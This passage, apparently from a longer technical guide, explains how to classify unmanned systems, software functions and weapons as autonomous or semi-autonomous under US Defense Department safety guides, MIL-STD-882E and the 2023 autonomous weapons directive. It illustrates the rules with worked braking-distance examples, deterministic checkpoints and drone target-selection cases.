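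None of the precepts in the 2007 guide applied to the homing torpedo, but all 36 in the 2021 edition do. Requiring consent to fire and human definition of targets makes sense for a torpedo. An abort function is harder to provide because communication with a torpedo under water is often not feasible. OSP-10 allows for this, but DSP-8 no longer does, because the 2021 version omits the words "if possible" from the end of the 2007 version. A torpedo without an abort function would therefore need a documented deviation.

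Classifying the ground sensor as an unmanned system has little benefit, because most of the precepts on weapons and movement do not apply to it. OSP-2 is useful, since a sensor may have lain for weeks in an area that is contaminated or that the enemy has visited. The 2007 guide required its makers to design for safe recovery whether or not anyone planned to recover it, while the 2021 guide requires this only if someone does.

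### One-way attack drones as aircraft or munitions

A one-way attack drone flies to its target and destroys itself in the attack. People call these machines both drones and munitions, sometimes in the same passage. A Just Security article describes the Turkish Kargu-2 as a "precision strike drone" and then calls it "the munition". The same article calls the American Switchblade 600 and the Russian V2U loitering munitions, but calls the Israeli Harpy a drone. The name is therefore poor evidence of which safety rules should apply.

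Recent Pentagon purchasing treats the drone and its explosive as separate items. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon reveals preferred munitions for one-way attack drones*, reported that the Pentagon named its preferred munitions for these drones in June 2026. Northrop Grumman and several startups were competing to supply low-cost payloads compatible with any drone design. Treating the munition as a payload is closer to treating the drone as an aircraft. It could also make it easier to follow OSP-4, which calls for loading and energizing weapons as late as possible. That is difficult if the warhead is built in at the factory. But the purchasing list does not classify drones for safety purposes, and after launch the drone and its payload are a single expendable weapon.

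The names of new Pentagon organizations don't clarify what counts as an unmanned system either. Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for "unmanned offensive and defensive systems". The position's short title, DRPM-UxS, includes the abbreviation UxS, which the 2021 safety guide also uses. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, described a memo that gives the planned command the mission of leading in "autonomous warfare" by building "cost-effective unmanned capabilities". The mission statement doesn't distinguish between the two terms. Either organization could easily work on a drone that a pilot steers all the way to its target, even though that drone would fail the 2021 guide's test of independence.

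For safety purposes, a program can use both labels, applying the precepts on control links, lost communications and aborting to the whole drone, and munitions standards to the warhead. The 2021 guide already suggests this approach, because its table for DSP-4 cites separate military standards for fuzes and for the ignition of rocket motors.

### Wording for a contract

None of the definitions handles all five machines well, so a program may do better to write its own. One possible version is:

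*An unmanned system is a powered machine that can carry out all or part of its mission with no operator aboard, whether people control it remotely or it controls itself, and whether or not anyone intends to recover it. The system includes its control station and communication links.*

This wording covers the remote-controlled vehicle on the slope, the one-way drone and the truck in both of its modes. It excludes planning software and a crewed aircraft whose autopilot works only with a pilot aboard. It also covers guided missiles and torpedoes. If the program wants to exclude these, the contract should list them by model and name the safety standard that covers each one. A general exclusion of "missiles" would reopen the argument about one-way drones.

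In doubtful cases, it is usually safer to include the machine and record deviations from the precepts that don't fit. This takes time, and a long list of irrelevant precepts can distract reviewers from the important ones, but an excluded machine may get no review against the precepts.

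## Classifying a software function as autonomous or semi-autonomous

Once a program has decided that its machine is an unmanned system, it has to classify the machine's software functions. Two safety documents use the terms "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" for this, but with different meanings. The Department of Defense's 2021 guide uses them for operating modes, which describe how much a function may do without a human. MIL-STD-882E uses them for software control categories, which describe whether anyone or anything can step in before faulty software causes a mishap. An automatic brake supervised by an operator could therefore be "supervised autonomous" under the guide and "autonomous" under the standard. The directive defines the terms a third way, for weapons only.

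### Operating modes from 2004 to 2021

The four modes come from NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2004), a glossary written by a working group of specialists from US government agencies and their contractors. The group first met in July 2003. Its first customer was the Army's Future Combat Systems program, but it kept the terms general enough for aircraft, ground vehicles and boats.

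| Mode | How the human and the machine share the work |
|---|---|
| Fully autonomous | The machine completes its mission, within a defined scope, without human intervention |
| Semi-autonomous | The operator, the machine or both plan and carry out the mission, with varying amounts of interaction |
| Teleoperation | The operator steers continuously, or sets one short goal after another, using video or other feedback from the machine |
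| Remote control | The operator steers continuously while watching the machine directly, and the machine takes no initiative |

The glossary also includes "human supervised", but only as a type of interaction, in which a person monitors the machine and mostly intervenes at the level of the whole mission. It has no separate mode for a machine that acts alone while someone holds a stop button. Such a machine would probably count as semi-autonomous, since that definition is loose enough to cover nearly everything between teleoperation and full autonomy.

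The Department of Defense's 2007 guide adopted the four names as examples of a "mode of control", which it kept separate from two other properties. The "level of authority" is how much of the machine a given controller may use, from receiving its images second-hand (level I) to full control including deployment and recovery (level V). The "level of control" is what the controller directs, from a single actuator to a group of vehicles. The 2021 glossary has neither term, so a contract that limits what a second control station may do could use the five levels of authority from the 2007 guide.

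NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008) tightened two of the 2004 definitions. A fully autonomous machine also had to adapt to operational and environmental conditions, and a semi-autonomous one had to be capable of autonomous operation between human interactions. A drone that flies a fixed course regardless of wind or traffic could meet the 2004 definition of "fully autonomous" but not the 2008 one, so a contract that cites "the NIST definition" needs to specify which year's version it means.

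The 2021 guide has semi-autonomous, supervised autonomous and fully autonomous modes. It adds supervision as a mode and drops teleoperation and remote control. Its modes describe what people have permitted the system to do, whereas NIST described a fully autonomous machine by its ability, as one that "is expected to accomplish its mission" alone. With flexible autonomy, people can change these permissions after deployment, either for one function at a time or for groups of functions that are only safe to switch together. For example, a commander might let trucks follow a route unsupervised on a test range but require supervision in a town. The guide also allows a program to restrict switching for functions that exist to reduce risk, presumably including collision avoidance.

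The new set has two gaps. It has no mode for a function that a human performs directly, although the guide's table for DSP-15 calls for a quick switch from any autonomous mode to a "manual mode of operation". A program can fill this gap with NIST's teleoperation and remote control. The second gap, which matters more for safety, is in the definition of a supervised autonomous mode. This mode "enables a human operator to intervene and terminate selected operations", but the definition doesn't require the intervention to come in time, so a stop button that works a second too late still satisfies it.

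### Why the guide can define "fully autonomous" and deny that any machine is

Section 3.3.2 of the 2021 guide says that no unmanned system is fully autonomous, but that such a system can perform "autonomous functions". This is compatible with the glossary's definition of "fully autonomous" because the guide assigns modes to individual functions, so one aircraft can navigate alone and still need an operator's approval to fire. The guide's discussion of testing describes the three modes as levels of autonomy that people may grant a machine for a particular function, and plots each function separately on a chart of autonomy against decision-making ability.

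A machine that performs every function in fully autonomous mode would still depend on people for some things. The table for DSP-14 requires human consent to start a mission, and the human commander keeps the authority to revoke or reassign control.

The sensible reading of the glossary entry is that the machine needs no human help for a particular task, because the entry ends with the words "a specified task". The entry obscures this a little by describing a mode in which the system may perform "all designed functions" without further human intervention, which sounds like a property of the whole machine. NIST had already noted in 2004 that people could assign autonomy levels to tasks smaller than a mission.

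In a contract, "the vehicle shall be fully autonomous" is therefore a poor requirement. "The vehicle shall follow a planned route in fully autonomous mode" is better because it at least identifies the function, so engineers can ask what happens if that function fails.

### The five software control categories

Engineers assess most hazards by combining the severity of a mishap with its probability. For software, the Department of Defense's MIL-STD-882E replaces probability with the degree of control the software has over hazardous hardware, because engineers can't base the failure probability of a single software function on historical data. The categories below come from the standard's 2012 text.

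| Category | Software that acts | Software that informs |
|---|---|---|
| 1, autonomous | Controls potentially hazardous hardware, and no control entity can detect the problem and intervene to prevent the mishap | – |
| 2, semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to detect the problem and intervene | Displays information on which an operator must act immediately, so that a fault or delay in the display can lead to a mishap |
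| 3, redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a control entity must complete, with redundant, independent safeguards for each defined hazardous condition | Supplies safety-critical information for critical decisions, with several redundant, independent safeguards for each hazardous condition |
| 4, influential | – | Supplies safety-related information for an operator's decisions, but the operator need not act to avoid a mishap |
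| 5, no safety impact | Has no control over safety-significant hardware | Supplies and carries no safety-significant information |

The standard's category names do not match the guide's operating modes. In the guide, a "semi-autonomous" function needs a human to approve its important decisions before it carries them out. In the standard, "semi-autonomous" software acts first and something else has time to stop it, which is closer to the guide's supervised mode.

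| What a human can do about the function | Operating mode | Likely software control category |
|---|---|---|
| Must approve the action first | Semi-autonomous | 3 if redundant safeguards cover each hazard, otherwise usually 2 |
| Can stop the action in time | Supervised autonomous | 2 |
| Can stop the action, but too late | Supervised autonomous | 1 |
| Nothing | Fully autonomous | 1, or 2 if an independent device can stop the action in time |

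These matches apply only to functions that can cause harm. For example, software that sorts photographs after a mission may run in fully autonomous mode and still belong in category 5.

Two notes in the standard's table can cause disputes. The note to category 1 includes complex software with interacting parallel processors and multiple interfaces, while the note to category 2 describes moderately complex software with no parallel processing or few interfaces. Many camera-based detection systems run on parallel processors, so a reviewer could put one in category 1 even if an operator had a full minute to intervene. The main definitions depend on whether intervention is possible, which is probably the better test, but the program should agree on this with its reviewers before classifying any functions.

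The other problem is the phrase "safety-related" in category 4. Elsewhere in the standard, that term covers only marginal and negligible severities. Under that definition, category 4 could never apply to a catastrophic or critical hazard, yet the matrix assigns testing to category 4 at both severities. The phrase makes sense in category 4 only in its everyday meaning.

### From a category to the required testing

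The standard combines the category with the severity of the possible mishap to give a software criticality index from 1 to 5, where 1 requires the most work.

| Category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2, semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3, redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4, influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
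| 5, no safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each index sets a "level of rigor", the minimum depth of analysis and testing.

| Index | What the program must analyze | Safety testing | Risk level to record if the work is missing or incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | In-depth | High |
| 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | In-depth | Serious |
| 3 | Requirements and architecture | In-depth | Medium |
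| 4 | Nothing specified | Safety-specific, without the "in-depth" requirement | Low |
| 5 | Nothing, once safety engineers have confirmed that the function has no safety role | None | Not a safety matter |

Classifying a function as semi-autonomous (category 2) instead of autonomous (category 1) changes the index only if the possible mishap is critical, in which case the code no longer has to be analyzed. Both categories lead to index 1 for catastrophic mishaps, and they also share the same index for marginal mishaps and for negligible ones. Category 3 makes a bigger difference because it reduces the required work for catastrophic, critical and marginal mishaps.

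The last column of the table applies only when the program skips or fails to finish the required work, so an index of 1 is not in itself a High risk. If work is missing, the program manager must decide, on record, whether to pay for it or to prepare a formal risk assessment so that the appropriate official can accept the risk.

The armed services' software safety specialists explain how to assign the index in Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018). Engineers first divide the system into functions, including any hidden or unintended ones, and then consider how each can go wrong. The guidance has four failure scenarios. Applied to an automatic brake, they might look like this:

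- The function is unavailable, so the vehicle doesn't brake.
- It malfunctions, so the vehicle brakes too weakly.
- It works out of sequence, for instance by applying the brake before it has disengaged the motor.
- It works at the wrong time, so the vehicle stops dead in front of a following truck.

Each scenario can have its own consequence, and engineers assign the function the worst severity among them before counting any mitigation. They then choose the control category, read the index from the matrix, and design, code and test the function to that level. If an early analysis covers only high-level functions, the lower-level functions will probably inherit the same criticality.

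The 2021 guide described these tasks as sufficient for the time being when combined with other testing, but predicted that the analytical techniques behind them would fall short as autonomous software grew larger and more complex. A program that can't complete the tasks may be unable to certify the software, and therefore the system. Software that learns makes this harder, for reasons related to cognitive autonomy.

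### An example with a braking vehicle

The numbers in this example are illustrative. An unmanned vehicle is driving at 30 km/h when its camera shows a person standing 25 m ahead. The software should brake but doesn't. The only backup is an operator who watches the video and can send a stop command. The radio delay and the operator's reaction take 2 s in total, and then the vehicle brakes at 4 m/s².

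The vehicle travels at full speed during the delay and then slows to a stop. For speed *v* in meters per second, delay *t* and deceleration *a*, the stopping distance is *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*).

| Speed | Distance during the delay | Braking distance | Total | Can the operator prevent the collision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h (8.33 m/s) | 16.7 m | 8.7 m | 25.3 m | No |
| 20 km/h (5.56 m/s) | 11.1 m | 3.9 m | 15.0 m | Yes |

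At 30 km/h, the braking function belongs in category 1, because the operator can't prevent the mishap. At 20 km/h, it can move to category 2, provided the operator counts as an independent safety mechanism. The operating mode is supervised autonomous at both speeds.

If the vehicle is light enough that the worst credible injury is a permanent partial disability, MIL-STD-882E rates the severity as critical. At 30 km/h, the index is 1, and the program must analyze the requirements, architecture, design and code. At 20 km/h, the index is 2, and the program does not have to analyze the code. It must do in-depth safety testing at either speed.

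The saving could be large if the detection software is a commercial product whose maker refuses to release the code. The standard counts commercial software as software, so it still has to be analyzed. Without the code, the program can't finish the tasks required at index 1 and has to record a High contribution to risk. It can finish the index 2 tasks if the maker shares the requirements, architecture and design.

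A full-size truck could kill a pedestrian at either speed, so the severity is catastrophic and the index stays at 1 whether or not the operator can stop the truck. The lower speed is still worthwhile because it makes the mishap less likely, but it does not reduce the software analysis required.

At 30 km/h, the vehicle overshoots by only about 35 cm, and a total delay of 1.95 s instead of 2 s would let it stop just short of the person. A contractor with a slightly faster radio could therefore claim category 2. It would be unwise to accept a classification that depends on 50 milliseconds, so the program should calculate with the slowest credible reaction, the worst link delay and the weakest braking. The result at 20 km/h is less sensitive to delay, since the operator and the link could together take up to 3.8 s and the vehicle would still stop in time.

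The standard's wording also makes the function hard to classify. When a vehicle travelling at 30 km/h brakes late, it still slows to about 6 km/h before hitting the person. Category 1 covers software where a control entity can't intervene "to preclude" the mishap, while category 2 covers software where independent mechanisms can "mitigate or control" it. Late braking mitigates the collision but doesn't preclude it, so the function arguably fits both definitions. Category 1 is the safer choice because a vehicle that still hits people after its backup has worked should not qualify for less analysis.

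### Whether an operator is an independent safety mechanism

The definitions in the Department of Defense's MIL-STD-882E cover neither "control entity" nor "independent safety mechanism". "Mechanism" suggests a device, so a strict reviewer could say that a person never counts. The rest of category 2 points the other way. One note describes fault detection that notifies a control entity of "required safety actions", and the part on displays expressly relies on an operator's response. An operator can therefore count, but the word "independent" has to mean something. In the braking example, it should mean at least this:

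- The operator can notice the danger without help from the software that has failed. An alarm from the detection software is useless if that software never saw the person.
- The stop command reaches the brakes by a path that the failed software can't block.
- The operator has enough time, even with the longest credible delay.

The standard's note on displays in category 2 appears to contain a drafting error. It includes the assumption that the time available "does not exceed" the time required for an adequate response. Taken literally, this means the operator must have no time to spare. The 30 km/h case would satisfy the condition, with 1.96 s available and 2 s required, and the 20 km/h case would not. The drafters surely intended the opposite. A program should reverse the comparison in its contract and get the wording approved, since the standard requires formal approval for tailored versions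 of the software tables.

The 2-second figure also assumes that someone is watching this vehicle's video at that moment. The Department of Defense's 2007 guide acknowledged that there was no quantifiable data on how many unmanned systems one person can operate, or on when an operator has too much information to handle. If one person will supervise four vehicles, the program needs a delay figure measured under those conditions.

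Under the 2021 guide, a control entity may be software, so the backup in category 2 could be a separate monitoring program instead of an operator. But the software that caused the problem can't serve as its own backup.

### Deterministic checkpoints

A monitoring program of this kind is one form of what the Department of Defense's 2021 guide calls a deterministic checkpoint. Software is deterministic if it always gives the same output for the same input. The checkpoint is a point at which an operator or a program can review the behavior that the machine's software has planned, and then approve it or intervene. With flexible autonomy, the sequence is roughly as follows:

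1. The checkpoint issues a task to the autonomous function.
2. The function produces a plan.
3. The checkpoint compares the plan with fixed bounds, such as a maximum speed.
4. The checkpoint authorizes the plan or withholds authorization, depending on the result. In semi-autonomous mode, it sends the plan and the result to a human operator for a go/no-go decision.

The guide's main example is ASTM F3269-17, an industry standard for unmanned aircraft. It puts a safety monitor and one or more recovery functions around a complex function that engineers can't fully verify. The monitor and recovery functions are simple enough to verify, and they keep the aircraft within bounds even if the complex function behaves unpredictably.

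In the braking example, a checkpoint could use a separate distance sensor and its own connection to the brakes. If the checkpoint reacts in 0.2 s, a vehicle traveling at 30 km/h stops in about 10.3 m, well short of the person. Because this independent mechanism has time to intervene, the main braking software can move from category 1 to category 2 without reducing the vehicle's speed or requiring a faster operator.

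This works only if the checkpoint is separate from the main software. A checkpoint that relies on the main software's picture of the road will approve a plan to drive straight ahead, because that picture contains no person. DSP-9 calls for appropriate physical and functional partitioning of safety-significant software, which supports using separate hardware here.

The checkpoint also needs its own analysis, because MIL-STD-882E treats any item that mitigates a critical or catastrophic hazard as safety-critical. Some of the work therefore moves from the main software to the checkpoint, but a short, deterministic program is much easier to analyze down to its code than a large detection system. The analysis should include false alarms, since a vehicle that stops without reason can cause a collision behind it.

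The guide's definition is too loose for a contract. It says the control entity "may review" the plan, so a checkpoint could exist without checking anything. It also counts human review as a deterministic checkpoint, although two operators, or the same operator on different days, can respond differently to the same plan. A contract should say that the checkpoint *shall* compare each plan with stated limits, and should specify whether a program or a person makes the comparison.

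### Bounds on time, space and authority

Section 3.3.2 of the 2021 guide recommends five bounds on every safety-significant autonomous function, as appropriate to its risks. In two of them, a human operator authorizes or oversees the function. The other three limit how long it may run, where it may run and how much it may influence the machine's movement. Where human authorization or oversight isn't feasible, the guide recommends considering deterministic checkpoints to enforce these limits.

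A bound moves a function to a less demanding software control category only if it gives an independent mechanism time to prevent the mishap.

| Bound | Example for the vehicle | Effect on the category of the braking function |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Permission to drive unsupervised expires after 10 minutes | None, because a collision takes only seconds |
| Space | The vehicle may drive only on a fenced road | None, although a collision becomes less likely |
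| Authority over movement | A separate governor limits the speed to 20 km/h | From 1 to 2, if the operator has an independent way to stop the vehicle |

The fence doesn't lower the severity used in the matrix either, because the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities use the severity before mitigation, and the fence is a mitigation. The fence can still lower the probability in the ordinary risk matrix.

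The result depends on the hazard. If the danger is that a drone will leave a test range and crash in a town, a bound on space may be the most useful one. A separate monitor that ends the flight at the boundary can prevent the mishap, so the navigation software can move to category 2. A time limit can also help if it expires before the drone could reach the town.

The speed governor also has to be independent of the main driving software. If that software enforces the 20 km/h limit, one fault could both disable the automatic brake and let the vehicle speed up, and the operator would again react too late. A written instruction to drive slowly gives even less protection than a limit enforced by the main software.

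A function moves to category 3 only if a control entity has to complete each command and redundant safeguards cover each hazardous condition. A bound alone is not enough. Requiring an operator's confirmation suits dangerous actions that can wait, such as entering a road junction. It does not suit emergency braking, because a 2 s wait for confirmation could make the vehicle more dangerous while putting the function in a less demanding category on paper. Approval steps should therefore apply only to actions that create a hazard, so that protective actions can work without them.

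### Recording the two classifications

In a hazard record, the word "autonomous" alone could refer to either scale. The program should write "supervised autonomous mode" or "software control category 1" in full and keep the two in separate columns, as in this example for the light vehicle.

| Function | Operating mode | Control category | Severity | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes for people at up to 30 km/h, with the operator as the only backup | Supervised autonomous | 1 | Critical | 1 |
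| Brakes for people at up to 20 km/h, with a separate governor and an independent stop command | Supervised autonomous | 2 | Critical | 2 |
| Shows a warning on which the operator must act at once to avoid a ditch | None, because the software only informs | 2 | Critical | 2 |
| Sorts photographs after the mission | Fully autonomous | 5 | None | 5 |

A contract could require this with a sentence such as:

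*For each function, the contractor shall record the operating mode and the software control category separately, together with the hazard, its severity before mitigation, and the longest delays assumed for detection, communication and operator reaction.*

The classification can become outdated when the machine changes. MIL-STD-882E recommends reassessing the categories when older software becomes part of a larger group of connected systems. Flexible autonomy can also make the classification outdated, even if the software stays the same. If the braking function is in category 2 only because an operator is watching, it belongs in category 1 once a commander switches it to fully autonomous mode in the field, because the operator is no longer there as a backup. The program should therefore either classify each function for the least supervised mode the design allows or prevent people from selecting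 that mode.

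## Classifying a weapon as autonomous or semi-autonomous

Weapons need a third classification in addition to the operating modes and the software control categories. Under the directive, a weapon's class depends on who selects its targets, and the class helps determine whether senior officials must approve the weapon. The three classifications can differ for the same weapon. For example, a missile that steers itself to a tank and cannot be called back may run software in control category 1, "autonomous", but still be a semi-autonomous weapon because a soldier selected the tank.

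### The directive's definitions

The classification rests on five definitions in the Department of Defense's 2023 directive, paraphrased here.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon system | After activation, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator |
| Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system | An autonomous weapon system whose operators can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, even if the weapon fails |
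| Semi-autonomous weapon system | After activation, it is intended to engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator selected |
| Target selection | Identifying one target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement |
| Specific target group | A discrete group of potential targets, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks |

An operator-supervised weapon is still autonomous, so adding a stop button does not make a weapon semi-autonomous. The directive counts a weapon as operator-supervised only if the operator can stop it in time. A ship's gun that can shoot down a friendly aircraft before anyone can react does not meet that definition, though it may be in the 2021 guide's supervised mode. It therefore does not qualify for the exemptions from senior review that depend on supervision.

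The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find and track potential targets, alert an operator to them, rank the ones the operator selects, time the shot and guide the munition to impact, as long as the operator keeps control of the decision to select targets. The 2023 text dropped the word "human" before "operator" but still defines an operator as a person, so approval by a second piece of software doesn't count.

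### Who selected the target

A person can select a group of targets and let the weapon choose among them. In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukrainian quadcopters attacked airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, while the drones could correct course after losing the radio link, prioritize targets with computer vision and detonate by themselves. Drones used this way would be semi-autonomous under the directive because a person chose each group.

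The definition requires a discrete group of targets, which rules out general classes of target and specific types, such as one model of tank. If a technician loads images of a tank model into a drone's library and the drone later finds and attacks such a tank, the drone, not the technician, selected the target.

Some homing munitions lock on to a target only after launch. The directive classifies them as semi-autonomous if they rely on tactics and procedures to maximize the chance that, when the seeker switches on, the only targets in its view are ones an operator selected. A munition fired at a tank may be unable to tell it from a similar one nearby, so the crew has to choose a time and firing position that keep other tanks out of the seeker's view.

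The weapon's class then depends on a procedure, and MIL-STD-882E ranks procedures among the weakest remedies for a hazard. If the wrong tank drives into view, the missile may destroy it, and the weapon will still be classed as semi-autonomous. A hazard analysis should therefore treat the procedure as a safeguard that can fail, and should not count the semi-autonomous label as evidence of safety.

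The Department of Defense's definition of target selection became less clear in 2023. Its 2012 directive defined selection as the "determination" that a target is to be engaged, while the 2023 version defines it as the "identification" of a target for engagement. But software in a semi-autonomous weapon may also identify potential targets. If the software identifies a truck as a rocket launcher and an operator approves the attack, the operator selected the target under the 2012 wording, but someone could argue from the 2023 wording that the software did. A contract can avoid this argument by defining target selection as *the decision to attack a particular target or discrete group of targets*.

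### A tank formation that scatters

Just Security describes a case that the definitions don't settle. A brigade launches a drone swarm against a formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have split up to seek cover. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, even within a fixed search area.

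The formation was clearly a specific target group when the brigade selected it. The longer it has been since someone last saw the tanks, the harder it is to find the same ones again. If, say, a tank averages 30 km/h across this ground and may have gone in any direction, the area it could be in grows with the square of the time since the last sighting.

| Time since the last sighting | Farthest a tank can have moved | Area it could be in |
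|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 1 km | 3 km² |
| 5 minutes | 2.5 km | 20 km² |
| 20 minutes | 10 km | 314 km² |

The drones also need time to fly there, so the area would be even larger than 314 km². It may well contain tanks from other units, including friendly ones. Whether the swarm is autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on what its designers intend it to do in this situation.

| Intended behavior when the formation breaks up | Likely class |
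|---|---|
| The drones attack the same tanks, which a surveillance drone has tracked without a break since the selection | Semi-autonomous |
| The drones ask an operator for a new selection or end the attack | Semi-autonomous |
| The drones attack any tank of the same model inside the search area | Autonomous |
| The drones attack tanks that their software judges likely to have belonged to the formation | Doubtful |

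The third behavior makes the swarm autonomous because a tank model is a type of target, not a specific target group. Limiting the search area doesn't change this. A separate rule in the directive requires weapons of both classes to complete engagements within a time and area consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators, or else to stop or get more input from an operator. A search within a limited area can satisfy that rule while the machine still selects the targets.

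The best argument for still calling the swarm semi-autonomous is based on the directive's passage on homing munitions, which accepts that a munition might encounter a target nobody selected, provided procedures make this unlikely. The argument is persuasive if the drones arrive over open desert two minutes after the sighting, but after more than 20 minutes, a launch procedure can do little to keep other tanks out of their view.

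The fourth behavior is harder because the directive sets no level of confidence at which a match counts. A program could get an answer before it commits to a design, since the directive's Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group advises the armed services, on request, on whether a weapon needs senior approval. If the program wants the swarm to remain semi-autonomous, the contract could include a rule such as this one:

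*The weapon shall engage only vehicles that it has matched to the group the operator selected, by continuous tracking or by features recorded at selection. If it cannot make the match, it shall request a new selection or end the engagement.*

The program would still have to set an acceptable error rate for matching by recorded features, because two tanks of the same model can look alike. Just Security also cautions that if the drones attack scattered tanks in a way that violates the law of armed conflict, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be legally responsible.

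### What a weapon can do and what its users permit

A weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets on its own, and semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Because the first definition depends on capability and the second on intended use, a weapon that could choose its own targets fits both if its users require a person to approve each strike.

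The Israeli Harpy is the simpler case because its use matches its capability. This drone has been able to detect, attack and destroy enemy radar emitters since the early 1990s. Just Security describes it as arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. That seems right if its users specify only a type of emitter, because then no person has selected the particular radar it hits.

Anduril's Altius can reportedly attack alone, but its operators reportedly approve each strike. It is therefore autonomous if judged by its ability but semi-autonomous if judged by its use. Just Security resolves this by calling a weapon fully autonomous if it is "able and authorized" to select and engage targets alone. That test is sensible, but the directive's definition includes only ability and omits authorization.

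The directive's review rules exempt semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which "they are intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". A weapon's ability to operate autonomously therefore triggers a review only if it has a mode intended for that purpose, however rarely anyone plans to use it.

A test based on ability alone would send many weapons to senior officials for review because their software could do more than anyone plans to use. A test based on intended use avoids this, but intentions can change much faster than hardware. If a single setting removes the approval step, a unit could turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one in the field. The directive makes combatant commanders, who run US military operations in a region or a field such as cyber warfare, responsible for preventing unapproved changes of this kind. That protection still depends on people following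 a procedure, and designers can do more by leaving the autonomous mode out of the fielded software or locking it so that operators can't select it.

Outside observers sometimes cannot determine whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described the possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya, including the Turkish Kargu-2 drone. Some analysts concluded from reports of attacks without a data link that the drone had been fully autonomous there. Its maker, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes.

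A safety record should therefore state separately whether the weapon can select targets, whether its users are allowed to let it, and what prevents it from doing so when they are not.

### What the directive excludes

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive does not apply to:

- autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities
- unarmed platforms, with or without people aboard
- unguided munitions
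- munitions that an operator guides manually, for example by laser or wire
- mines
- unexploded ordnance
- autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems

The directive excludes mines, even though many come close to the definition of an autonomous weapon. A sea mine that explodes when it senses a ship, for example, needs no operator after someone arms it. The directive also excludes cyber tools, so it covers a drone that jams a radar but not malware that shuts the same radar down.

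None of these exclusions exempts a system from safety requirements. An unarmed reconnaissance drone must still meet MIL-STD-882E if its contract requires the standard, and the 2021 guide's precepts can apply to it.

Excluding unarmed platforms creates a problem when one machine finds the target and another fires. Suppose an unarmed drone selects a truck and sends its position to an armed drone, which attacks without human approval. Reviewers who assess the drones separately could classify the first as unarmed and the second as a weapon that only follows instructions. But together the drones select and engage a target without an operator, so the program should classify them as one weapon system.

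The same difficulty arises with software on a server. CSIS argues that the Pentagon still looks mainly at the drone or munition, although the software that commands it may make the lethal decision. It proposes that the definition cover any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether the agent is built into a munition or runs as software that directs one. The definition arguably already covers such software when it is part of a weapon system, but an explicit rule would remove the doubt.

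CSIS would also include any agent inside the military whose actions can lead to a kill. This is much broader than its own proposed definition and could cover a program that sorts reconnaissance photographs for an analyst. Reviewers would need a way to separate software that selects targets from software that informs the selection.

### Which weapons need senior review

Under the Department of Defense's 2023 directive, an autonomous weapon normally goes through two reviews, one before formal development and one before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second. For a major program, formal development begins at Milestone B, the decision that starts engineering work on the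 product. Fielding means making the weapon available for operational use, even as a prototype.

The directive exempts four kinds of weapon, according to their intended use:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode.
2. Operator-supervised weapons that defend installations or platforms with people on them against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only materiel targets (objects, not people).
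3. Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again only against materiel targets.
4. Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel targets.

| Weapon and use | Who selects the target | Class | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone that homes in on a tank an operator marked on a screen | Operator | Semi-autonomous | No |
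| Missile that picks one tank from a formation an operator selected | Operator, as a group | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Gun on a crewed ship that shoots down a salvo of missiles unless an officer stops it | Gun | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
| The same gun, set to fire on swimmers | Gun | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
| Drone that finds and jams enemy radars alone | Drone | Autonomous | No |
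| Drone that finds and destroys enemy radars alone | Drone | Autonomous | Yes |

An exemption covers only this extra review. The weapon still needs the ordinary approvals and testing, and its design must still allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive also calls for acquisition guidance requiring programs to document why a weapon is exempt, once before formal development and again before fielding. A safety team should ask for that document because it records the intended use on which the classification depends.

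An earlier approval doesn't cover every later version. The weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that they fall outside what officials approved. A software update that lets a radar-hunting drone attack vehicles as well would probably require a new review.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. The Emerging Technology Observatory summarizes a legislative provision requiring the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees of such a waiver within 30 days, with the reason and expected duration. A program that wants a waiver should check whether the provision is in force.

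A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review process for any particular weapon. Unless the department releases its decisions, contractors and other outsiders can't look up how officials have interpreted "specific target group" in past reviews.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

Several of these rules are newer than the 2021 guide, which relies on the Department of Defense's 2012 directive.

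| Subject | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised weapons | "Human-supervised" | "Operator-supervised" |
| Specific target group | No definition | A discrete group, not a class or type of target |
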